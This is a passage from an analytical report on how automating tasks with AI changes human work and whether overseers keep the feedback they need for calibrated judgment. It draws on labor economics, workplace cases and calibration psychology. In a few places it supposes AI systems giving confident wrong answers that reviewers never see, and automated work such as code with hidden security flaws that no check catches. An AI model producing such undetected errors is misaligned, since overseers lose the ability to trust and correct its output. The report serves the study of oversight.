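### More expert jobs and less expert ones

The desk's remaining judgments were the same as before, but removing tasks from a real job can also change who is able to do it. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared two groups of American clerks whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving that requires training. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and kept counting, stocking and weighing goods.

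The economists' explanation assumes that anyone who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones, and that whoever holds a job must do every part of it that a machine does not. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who qualifies. When a machine takes over the easy tasks, qualified workers get more of the hard work done and earn more, while everyone else still can't do the job. When a machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

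Changes in clerks' employment and wages fit this well. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average inflation-adjusted wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

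To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They scored a description as more expert if it used rare, specialized words, like "conduit" in an electrician's task, rather than everyday language. When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its wages typically rose by about 1.8 percent and its employment fell by about 5 percent, compared with other occupations.

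Losing all routine tasks to automation would have lowered the expertise score in 127 occupations and raised it in 173. Relative wages fell where the score would have dropped and rose where it would have increased. The evidence on employment is weaker. When Autor and Thompson isolated the effect of losing routine tasks, they could not distinguish the change in employment from zero until they excluded four collapsing occupations, including telephone operators.

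Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise work requires, not how easy it is to check. But an inventory clerk's count takes little training and is easy to check, because anyone can count the shelf again. Computers probably left these clerks with work that was easier to check than what they did before. This is a counterexample to the idea that people always keep the less checkable work, though it comes from a time when machines took over whatever programmers could specify.

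The vocabulary score also works badly for managers. Phrases such as "improve efficiency" use plain words, so executive jobs score low relative to their pay, and among managers a higher score goes with slightly lower wages. These vague tasks are among the hardest to check, so the method is weakest on the work most relevant to this report.

### Passing problems upward

Automation can also change who sees which cases. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives the standard model of how firms sort them. Because some problems are rare, it would be wasteful to teach every employee to solve them all. Front-line workers therefore learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who in turn pass up what they cannot solve.

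The number of specialists a firm needs depends on how many problems reach them. Suppose each front-line worker meets one problem an hour and passes on 10 percent of them, and a specialist spends half an hour on each. One specialist can then support 1/(0.10 × 0.5) = 20 workers. If the front-line workers learn to solve 95 percent of their problems, the same specialist can support 40.

If an AI system takes over the front line and solves exactly the problems that workers there used to solve, the specialists' jobs don't change, but the former front-line workers either move up to harder problems or leave. The average problem that a person handles therefore becomes much harder.

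Hard problems in Garicano's model are rare, and a rare problem can be easy to check once someone has solved it. His workers also know when a problem is beyond them, so they pass it on. An AI system may instead give a confident wrong answer. People higher up then see the cases the system could not finish, but not necessarily the ones it got wrong.

### Checking only the end

Firms may also give AI a step that a person does better, because AI does the steps on either side of it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe a data scientist whose job has five steps: define the question, fetch the data, analyze them, draft a report and present it. AI could do the middle three in one go, with the data scientist checking only the report. Demirer and colleagues call this a *chain* and assume that checking the report takes the same effort however many earlier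 steps AI has done, so a longer chain saves human time as long as AI is reliable enough.

This overrides the usual rule of giving each step to whoever does it best, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI succeeds 90 percent of the time at fetching the data, 60 percent at the analysis and 90 percent at the report. A check takes ten minutes, and after a failure the data scientist has AI try again.

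- **The analysis alone:** AI needs 1/0.6 attempts on average, which costs 10/0.6 ≈ 16.7 minutes of checking. The data scientist can do the analysis by hand in 12 minutes, so it seems best left to a person.
- **A person in the middle:** the data and the report each cost 10/0.9 ≈ 11.1 minutes of checking. With 12 minutes for the analysis, the total is about 34 minutes.
- **One chain:** all three steps succeed together 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 48.6 percent of the time, so the total is 10/0.486 ≈ 20.6 minutes.

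Automating the whole chain of tasks is still the better option, even though AI is worse at the analysis. Which tasks people keep therefore depends partly on where each task sits in the workflow. Someone may lose a task that gave them good feedback because the tasks around it were easy to automate.

This calculation assumes that the data scientist always recognizes a bad report. If each check caught only half of the failures, about 35 percent of the reports approved from the chain would contain an error, compared with about 10 percent when a person does the analysis and checks the other two steps separately. The time per report would also fall, to 13.5 minutes, because the data scientist would send fewer reports back, so a firm that tracked only time would count the poor checking as a gain.

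Demirer and colleagues tested the model's predictions about which steps AI does. They combined ratings of what AI can do with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. They took the order of steps in each workflow from two sources, a catalog of business processes documented by practitioners and a set of sequences written by a language model. In both, the steps done by AI came in blocks far more often than by chance. Among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI were more likely to be done by AI too. AI also did a smaller share of the work in workflows where the steps suited to it were scattered. These results support the idea of chains, but the data do not show whether anyone checked the final output, or how well.

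An earlier draft of *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) said that with very capable AI "the human role shrinks to asking and judging". It suggested that this could still be a good job, and gave the example of the music producer Rick Rubin, who says that he has no technical ability and that artists pay him for confidence in his own taste. Rubin can see how the records sell, but someone who judges merger advice may get no such feedback on their judgment.

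### When checking costs too much

Chains need someone who can check the final output at an acceptable cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask what happens when nobody can. Their model gives every task two costs:

- **Cost to automate** = i/K. Here i ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and K stands for computing power combined with usable knowledge. As K grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate.
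- **Cost to verify** = w × t/S. Here w is the wage of the person checking, t is the time until the outcome becomes known, and S is that person's stock of experience.

In the second formula, Catalini and colleagues count the whole period in which an error could go undetected as part of the cost of verification, even if the check itself takes only an hour. A venture capitalist might review an investment in an afternoon but remains responsible for it until it succeeds or fails. By this formula, a task with a one-year delay costs 365 times as much to verify as one with a one-day delay. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some outcomes without waiting.

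A firm automates a task if that costs less than paying a person to do it. It can afford to verify the task if verification costs less than a set budget. These two tests divide all work into four zones. The percentages below are invented to show how the zones add up.

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: 40% | Runaway Risk Zone: 20% |
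| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: 25% | Pure Tacit Zone: 15% |

In this example, people keep the bottom row, which is 40 percent of all tasks, and can check most of it (25 percent of all tasks). A plumber's joint, for instance, is hard to automate and easy to check. The work that nobody can afford to check is split between people and AI, because a firm may automate such work and leave it unchecked. Catalini and colleagues worry more about the uncheckable work that goes to AI than about people being left with whatever is hard to check.

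They summarize the danger in a *measurability gap*, the share of tasks that firms can afford to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. Here that is (40 + 20) − (40 + 25) = −5 percentage points. The safe zone appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

gap = Runaway Risk Zone − Human Artisan Zone.

The share of work that is automated but uncheckable therefore exceeds the gap by the size of the artisan zone. In the example, the gap is negative, yet a fifth of all tasks are automated without an affordable check. The two figures are equal only when the artisan zone is empty, that is, when firms can automate every checkable task.

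The gap can also widen without any new danger. Suppose AI masters the whole artisan zone, so that its 25 percent moves into the safe zone. The gap rises from −5 to 20 points, although AI has taken over no additional tasks that people cannot check. People keep only the tacit 15 percent, none of it checkable. At that stage the model does lead to the worry that the work left to people becomes uncheckable because AI has taken everything else.

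Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the runaway zone drives the risk. They use the gap because the two figures are equal once AI can do every task. Their equation for *alignment drift*, the tendency of AI systems to move away from what people want, also uses the gap, but counts a negative gap as zero. For the example above, the equation therefore predicts no drift, even though a fifth of tasks run unchecked.

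The paper is entirely theoretical. It proves that the share of work AI can do grows with computing power, and that people can check less as their experience declines, but both results follow from how the cost formulas are written. The model also assumes that automation reduces the practice from which people, including junior staff, gain experience. The oversight left to people is unmeasurable by definition, however much checking technology improves, because once a check becomes measurable, as when a unit test replaces a reviewer, the model counts it as execution.

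One extension can reverse a central prediction. If experts' pay rises faster than their experience, the verification formula implies that checking becomes more expensive as experience grows, and that a loss of experience would make it cheaper. Whether this happens depends on how steeply pay rises with experience, which the paper does not estimate.

### What has happened in workplaces

IKEA's call centers are the most frequently cited case. In 2021 the company introduced a customer-service bot called Billie. According to CX Today, Billie could help 47 percent of the customers who used it in its first two years, and now helps 74 percent. If the number of customers using the bot had stayed the same, the cases it could not resolve would have fallen by about half, from 53 in every hundred to 26. PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* gives the 47 percent as a share of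 all inquiries, which would be a much larger achievement, since many customers may never have tried the bot. Instead of cutting jobs, IKEA retrained about 8,500 call-center employees to handle complex queries and sell interior design services remotely.

The work that people kept was harder, but much of it was still easy to check. *Inside Ikea's big bet on humans in the age of AI* (Zillman, 2026) describes a customer who called the remote-sales center in Helsingborg, Sweden, to order a custom countertop, a problem "far too unruly for AI to solve". Solving it took skill, but it is easy to check whether a countertop fits the kitchen.

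Interior design is more a matter of taste. Reuters' *IKEA bets on remote interior design as AI changes sales strategy* (2023) reports that British customers could pay £25 for a video call of 45 to 60 minutes and a list of suggested products. Although nobody can prove that a room is tasteful, IKEA can see whether the customer buys the furniture. CX Today reports that the remote-sales centers brought in €1.25 billion in the last fiscal year, up from €1.08 billion. The retrained staff's work therefore still has a quick, countable result, but a sale shows only that they persuaded the customer. Viewing time has the same weakness as a measure of good videos.

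Trattner (2026), in *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, treats IKEA's staff as checkers because they handle the calls that the bot could not resolve. That seems too broad a use of the word. The staff see only the cases in which the bot flagged a problem or the customer noticed one, and a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to call.

His example from Norwegian newspapers is closer to real checking. In September 2023 the country's largest paper, VG, ran an AI-written summary reporting that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. A photographer had actually taken pictures of him dressed as a Viking, and the AI system had misinterpreted one word. At the papers Trattner works with, an editor now reads every summary before publication. This is new human work, and each judgment is easy to check because anyone can compare the summary with the article. He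 also cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers in which 57 percent of managers said they had fixed or redone work by colleagues who relied too heavily on AI. The poll suggests that such checking is common but doesn't measure how much working time it takes.

In science, AI could shift human work toward testing if it helps researchers come up with hypotheses faster than they can run experiments. Researchers who then spent more time on experiments would get more ground truth than before, because an experiment can prove a hypothesis wrong. But as the backlog of untested hypotheses grew, they would also have to choose which ones to test. They would get little feedback on those choices, since nobody finds out what testing the rejected ideas would have shown.

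One retailer, a few newspapers and a poll cannot show what is typical. Much of the research so far concerns individual workers and tasks, but organizations as a whole decide how to divide work between people and AI. In *LAIbor Economics*, lecture slides from March, Autor (2026) wrote about how AI changes the design of organizations: "We know almost nothing about this so far".

### New work that is easy to check

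The editors who read summaries and the IKEA staff who sell kitchens both do work that their employers created or expanded after automation. If enough new work like this appears, people's jobs could give them as much feedback as before, and the premise that the remaining work gives poorer feedback would be false.

Judging by the past, new tasks tend to differ from the ones that machines take. Autor and Thompson classified 66 percent of the tasks that disappeared from job descriptions between 1977 and 2018 as routine, and 77 percent of the tasks that appeared as abstract. Only 17 percent of the new tasks were routine. But abstract work is not always hard to check. One new task for management support staff was to place product listings where they would get the most online traffic, and a web shop can count its visitors within hours. Another new task, protecting the company's data with firewalls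 and similar measures, is much harder to judge, because a year without a break-in may be due to luck rather than good security.

New tasks with quick, countable results may not stay with people for long, because developers need such results to train AI. Software can try thousands of placements for a product listing and keep the best. People are more likely to keep checkable work where something else limits automation. For example, a countertop has to be fitted by hand, and some customers will pay to talk to a person.

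Giving people more checkable work would also do little to improve the judgments that cause the worry. Suppose the insurance company adds 200 sales calls a month to its desk's work, bringing the total to 600 cases, and the result of each call is known the next day. The share of cases that are never scored falls from 25 percent to about 17 percent, and a third of all cases bring prompt feedback. But the staff learn only about selling insurance from that feedback, and nothing about the 100 judgments whose outcomes never arrive. If they spent the same time checking 200 of the AI system's quick decisions, they would at least learn the next day how often they catch its mistakes.

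## What feedback does for human judgment

The fourth premise is that good judgment and good calibration depend on feedback. If so, both should suffer at the insurance desk if it never learns how 100 of its judgments turned out. Psychologists have tested this premise since the 1950s on doctors, weather forecasters, intelligence analysts and people answering quiz questions. Prompt, accurate feedback usually helps, but some outcomes are too unpredictable for anyone to learn to judge, and feedback can also mislead.

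### When experience produces expertise

The standard account comes from two psychologists of opposing schools. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong. Gary Klein had spent much of his studying people like fire commanders, whose intuitions are often right. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

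1. The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs that really do go with the outcome.
2. The expert has had enough opportunity to learn those cues.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, because infections in infants have early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests turned positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found that they were using a range of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

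A stock trader fails the first condition. If public information could predict a stock's price, the price would already reflect it. The trader sees the result of every trade, but those results are mostly noise, so seeing more of them would teach the trader very little. Firefighters fail the second condition when they enter a skyscraper whose steel has unexpected damage to its heat shielding. The building may well give signs that it is about to collapse, but they have never had a chance to learn them.

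In *Competence in experts* (1992), James Shanteau compared whole professions and argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. In his review, experienced livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and poor at others.

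The successful professions tended to have predictable outcomes, repeated experience and good feedback. Because these advantages usually come together, we can't tell from Shanteau's lists how much feedback matters by itself. Psychiatrists, for example, get poorer feedback than grain inspectors, but they also judge people, who are harder to predict than grain.

Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, called a learning environment *kind* when its feedback is accurate and reliable, and *wicked* when feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes his examples of a meteorologist, who gets accurate and timely feedback on each forecast, and an emergency-room physician, who may treat a patient for an hour and never hear what happened next.

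Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. He got plenty of prompt feedback, and all of it seemed to confirm his hunches.

Even good conditions for learning do not guarantee skill. Baseball scouts had plenty of chances to learn which players succeed, but many still relied too much on a player's looks. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt sure of his judgment whenever he met a new candidate.

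People can also improve some judgments without feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality test. He fitted a separate formula to predict each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores and a person often doesn't. Goldberg needed the right diagnoses to test the formulas but not to build them. The method removes only inconsistency, so a formula will still copy any mistake its clinician makes consistently.

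### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

People can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Stuart Oskamp (1965) had clinical psychologists and psychology students read about a man named Joseph Kidd in four installments and answer the same multiple-choice questions after each one. Their accuracy went from 26 to 28 percent, while average confidence went from 33 to 53 percent. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. A long, coherent report could therefore reassure a reviewer without giving them better grounds to approve it.

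To score judgments that come with a probability, researchers often use the Brier score. For each judgment, they take the stated probability f and the outcome d, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average of (f − d)² over all the judgments, so a lower score is better. It can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

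- **Calibration error** is the squared gap between a stated probability and how often the event happened when the judge stated it, averaged over all judgments.
- **Resolution**, or discrimination, measures how well the judge separates cases that turn out differently. It is the squared gap between the success rate at each stated probability and the overall success rate, again averaged over all judgments.
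- **Uncertainty** is b(1 − b), where b is the overall success rate. It depends on the events and not on the judge.

Suppose three reviewers assess the same 100 proposals, half of which succeed. Anna gives every proposal a 50 percent chance of success. Ben and Carla pick out the same 50 as promising, and 40 of these succeed, compared with 10 of the other 50. Ben gives each promising proposal an 80 percent chance and each of the others 20 percent, while Carla gives them 100 and 0 percent.

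| Reviewer | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing a proposal. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) gives the similar example of a doctor who tells all expectant parents there is a 50 percent chance of a boy. Carla knows as much as Ben but overstates it. She could match his score by making her estimates less extreme, whereas Anna would have to learn something about proposals.

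A reviewer who is right on 55 percent of very hard cases, and reports 55 percent confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated. Hard cases therefore don't have to make people miscalibrated. If people do become overconfident on them, the cause must be how they form their confidence or what they can learn about their own record.

Reviewers need far more results to learn whether they have any skill than to learn that they are seriously overconfident. By the usual standard of two standard errors, it takes about 400 results to distinguish a reviewer who is right 55 percent of the time from one who is guessing between two options. A strategist who gets twenty results in ten years would need two centuries to collect that many. But a reviewer who claims 75 percent confidence and is right 55 percent of the time could notice the gap after about 25 results. A little feedback may therefore be enough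 to correct serious overconfidence, even when it is far too little to build skill.

In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Joseph Kadane and Sarah Lichtenstein (1982) conclude that a perfectly consistent judge who learns every outcome can expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, a consistent judge who sees no relevant difference between the events can expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent.

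Suppose an overseer gives an 80 percent probability to each of 100 claims about an AI system, and all 100 are true if one assumption holds and false otherwise. If the assumption is 80 percent likely to hold, each estimate is sensible, but the overseer will be right about either all the claims or none of them. Finding out whether the first claim was true would have settled the other 99.

### Weather forecasters, doctors and political experts

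American weather forecasters are the classic example of good calibration. Since 1965, the National Weather Service has given the public a percentage chance of rain. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, examined more than 17,000 such forecasts made in Chicago over four years. Across the whole range of probabilities, rain fell about as often as the forecasters predicted. When they said "30 percent", it rained about 30 percent of the time.

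Doctors did much worse in a study usually cited alongside it. For *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead had physicians at an outpatient clinic estimate the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough, and compared the estimates with chest X-rays. When the physicians put the chance near 90 percent, no more than about one patient in five had pneumonia. They did recognize which symptoms were better signs of pneumonia than others, so in Brier score terms their estimates had some resolution but very poor calibration.

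Doctors tend to get results for just the patients whose chances of illness they overestimate, so missing feedback does not seem to explain the error. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia more likely. Those X-rays would show them many false alarms. But while weather forecasters have to state a probability every day, doctors do not normally write one down before ordering an X-ray, so they have no number to compare with the results. The doctors may also have had a good reason to lean toward pneumonia, since missing a case is usually worse than taking an unnecessary X-ray.

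Philip Tetlock studied experts who get slow feedback on their judgments. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time, and those they called certain or nearly certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. Their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of well-informed newspaper readers.

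Kahneman and Klein conclude that the experts' task is impossible because history is too complex to predict far ahead. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their conclusion would explain why the experts were inaccurate but not why they were overconfident, since an expert who knew that long-term forecasts are mostly guesses could have given less confident probabilities.

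Later evidence suggests that political forecasters can be well calibrated when they answer shorter-term questions and see their scores. From 2011, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which thousands of volunteers predicted events that mostly resolved within a year. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore et al., 2017) found that over three years the volunteers were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points. The tournament differed from Tetlock's earlier study in its questions, participants and feedback, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

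Poor feedback does not always lead to overconfidence. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts. The analysts were underconfident, even though they rarely learn promptly how their forecasts turned out. They were especially cautious when they were likely to be held accountable for a mistake. An overseer who expects blame for approving something dangerous might be too cautious in the same way.

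### Does overconfidence grow with difficulty?

Many experiments have found that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. Stone and Opel showed people slides of artworks and asked which of two periods each came from. Before training, people were right about 57 percent of the time on the hard slides and overconfident by about 18 percentage points. On the easy slides, they were right about 74 percent of the time and overconfident by about 4 points.

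If the effect is real, the people who keep the hardest work will be the most overconfident. But Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of it comes from the way researchers measure it. They examined questions with two possible answers, on which people state a confidence between 50 percent, for a guess, and 100 percent, for certainty. They found several ways in which such a test can produce the effect even if people's confidence is sound:

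- **The ends of the scale.** Someone who is certain can only err downward when reporting a number, and someone who is guessing can only err upward. Random slips therefore make people look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.
- **The same error on both sides.** Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so any error in measuring accuracy affects both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose four groups all have a true accuracy and confidence of 75 percent, but by luck two of them score 70 and two score 80. The test will show that the first two found it harder and were overconfident by 5 points, and that the others found it easier and were underconfident by 5.
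- **Regression.** Confidence and accuracy are only loosely related, so a group with unusually low accuracy will tend to have confidence nearer the average. It will look overconfident, especially when the measurements are noisy.

Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's data for the first two problems. Before the correction, a 10-point drop in accuracy went with a rise of about 6 points in overconfidence. Afterward, it went with a rise of only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

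They also found that the choice of questions matters. Someone asked whether Rome or New York is farther north may pick New York because its winters are colder. Judging by climate usually works, but Rome is slightly farther north. Quiz writers like such questions. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results on questions chosen in the usual way with 35 on questions drawn at random from a defined group, such as all countries in the world.

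| Questions | Average confidence | Average accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by researchers | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Drawn at random | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

People were equally confident on the chosen and random questions, but less accurate on the chosen ones. Difficulty explains only part of the difference in overconfidence. On sets of each kind where people were right 65 percent of the time, they were overconfident by 10 points on the chosen questions and 5 on the random ones.

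This is good news about human judgment in general, but less so about the judgment of people whose easy cases have gone to AI. Their remaining cases are no longer a random sample of the work they learned from. Suppose a reviewer uses a rule of thumb that is right in 80 percent of 1,000 cases. AI then handles 600 of these cases, on which the rule was right 95 percent of the time. The rule gave 800 right answers overall and 570 on those 600, so it is right on only 230 of the remaining 400, or 57.5 percent. If the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of case apart and still expects to be right 80 percent of the time, they are overconfident by 22.5 points, although their skill hasn't changed.

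The reviewer could notice the problem after about twenty results if feedback is prompt, but may otherwise keep the old confidence for years. The gap between reviewers' confidence and their accuracy depends on which cases AI leaves to them. There may be no gap if AI hands over cases at random, or if reviewers recognize the cases on which their rule is weak.

Juslin and colleagues studied only general knowledge and excluded questions on which people had extensive professional experience. Experts may have a better sense of where their rules of thumb fail, though the physicians in the pneumonia study did not.

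### When people see the results of only some decisions

Feedback can also mislead when a decision determines which results the decider sees. Einhorn and Hogarth analyzed this problem in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), which asks why people trust their judgment when studies show that it is poor. For example, if 60 of 100 proposals would succeed, a reviewer with no skill who accepts 50 at random can expect to see about 30 of them succeed.

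| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 30 | 30 |
| Would fail | 20 | 20 |

The reviewer sees 30 successes among the 50 accepted proposals, a success rate of 60 percent. Nobody carries out the rejected ones, so the reviewer never learns that they were just as good. If the reviewer assumes that all 50 rejected proposals would have failed, they will believe they made 30 + 50 = 80 correct decisions out of 100. In fact only 20 of the rejected proposals would have failed, so they made 30 + 20 = 50 correct decisions, about as many as they would have made by flipping a coin.

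Einhorn and Hogarth showed that the success rate among accepted cases depends on the judge's skill, the share of all cases that would succeed, and the share the judge accepts. A judge with little skill can see a high success rate if most candidates are good, and a judge with modest skill can see one if only a few candidates are accepted. A university that admits one applicant in twenty will have many successful students, so its admissions officers may never discover how little their choices contribute to that success.

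Acceptance can also help a case succeed. A few years later, Einhorn described a waiter who is too busy to serve every table well. He gives the best service to the customers he thinks will tip generously, and their larger tips convince him that he can spot generous customers. To test his skill, he would have to serve some of the customers he doesn't expect to tip generously equally well.

*Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) draws the wider conclusion that poor judgment can last indefinitely if people can't learn well from the results they see. Economists and biologists often assume instead that poor judgment will correct itself because people learn from mistakes.

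Experiments have since tested how people deal with results they don't see. In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning showed people short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one with money in a game. Overall, people expected the strangers to be less trustworthy than they actually were. Participants who learned how every stranger had behaved became less cynical, but those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted did not correct their views as much, because they never saw that many of the people they had turned away would have been honest.

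Ebba Elwin and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Constructivist Coding* that when people get no result, they fill in the one they expected and remember it much like a real one. People then count a rejected candidate as a failure, which seems to confirm their decision to reject. In the experiment, people who saw results only for accepted cases still learned a good deal about which cases to accept, but became too pessimistic about the cases overall. Partial feedback can therefore build some skill while leaving people wrong about how good the rejected cases were.

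A person who reviews an AI system's work may face both problems. If the reviewer rejects a proposed experiment, nobody runs it. If the reviewer approves code with a hidden security flaw, the code may run for years without any sign of trouble, and the reviewer will count the approval as correct.

### Does calibration carry over to uncheckable work?

Reviewers could perhaps learn calibration on questions with known answers and then apply it to cases without them. This depends on how well calibration transfers from one task to another. The classic test, *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), offers more encouraging evidence about learning than about transfer. Participants completed eleven sessions of 200 probability judgments each. After every session, they saw how their stated probabilities compared with their results and discussed them for several minutes. They improved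 considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback.

The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions gave the same pattern. About a third of all participants had used probabilities well on some tasks before training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why.

Part of the reason for the limited transfer may be that calibration and knowledge of a subject are separate skills, as Stone and Opel's experiment suggests. They gave one group feedback on its calibration, taught another group art history, and gave a third group neither. On the hard slides, the feedback group's overconfidence fell from 19 to 11 points, but its resolution did not improve. The art history group's accuracy rose from 57 to 71 percent and its resolution improved, but its overconfidence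 did not fall. On the easy slides, the art history group's overconfidence rose from 4 to 11 points because its confidence grew more than its accuracy.

The group with calibration feedback improved mainly by avoiding extreme answers. Most of its members' estimates lay between 30 and 70 percent, while the other groups often answered 0 or 100. That habit would be easy to carry over to another task, but it helps only people who were already overconfident at that task.

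Kelly and Mandel found that this limit matters in practice. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial calibration course lasting three or four hours. The analysts answered two kinds of question about city populations. In one, they said whether a statement was true and how confident they were. In the other, they gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the right figure.

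The analysts' ranges were much too narrow. Averaged over the tests before and after the course, they contained the right figure only about 56 percent of the time. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident by about 12 points on average. The course made them less confident on both kinds of question, which greatly improved their ranges but worsened their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions. The analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely than others to improve on the other (r = −0.10 for bias), although both tasks drew on the same knowledge.

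If Kelly and Mandel had tested only the ranges, the course would have looked like a clear success. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice, and another course might give more attention to underconfidence. But the same problem could arise in training overseers. If nobody can check overseers' real judgments, nobody will know whether those judgments are overconfident or underconfident, or whether lower confidence would help.

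Training has produced small but real gains in forecasting answers to new questions about the world. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports on volunteers in the intelligence tournament who were randomly assigned to training or no training. Less than an hour of training improved accuracy, measured by the Brier score, by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students forecast college football over 11 weeks. Under half an hour of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced their overconfidence.

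These gains carried over from the training to new questions, but every question had an answer within weeks or months. No experiment can directly measure transfer to work whose correct answers never become known, because there are no results to compare with the stated probabilities. Researchers have to use substitute tasks with known answers, which can show whether calibration carries over to a different task, but they still have to argue that the substitute resembles the uncheckable work.

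Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job but not at others that look similar, which they call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors may be good with figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Similarly, a reviewer's record on checkable code may be a poor guide to their judgment of a research plan.

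The closest available evidence comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, in which Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter-range forecasts. A record on short-range questions may therefore be some guide to long-range ones on the same topic, but Tetlock and colleagues could discover this only because the long-range outcomes eventually became known.

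## How well people review the cases left to them

Automation changes which tasks people keep, and automatic tests also change which errors reach them. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 small programs, of which 100 are faulty. In 80 of these, the fault is of a kind the company's tests check for, such as a wrong total, and the tests catch 95 percent of them. The other 20 have faults the tests don't check for, such as leaking customers' data.

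| | Before the tests | After the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 1,000 | 924 |
| Faults the tests can detect | 80 | 4 |
| Faults invisible to the tests | 20 | 20 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2.6% |
| Invisible share of all faults | 20% | 83% |

The programs that pass are much better than the original batch, and the tests added no new faults. Invisible faults rise from 20 to 83 percent of the total only because most of the others are gone, which is another composition effect.

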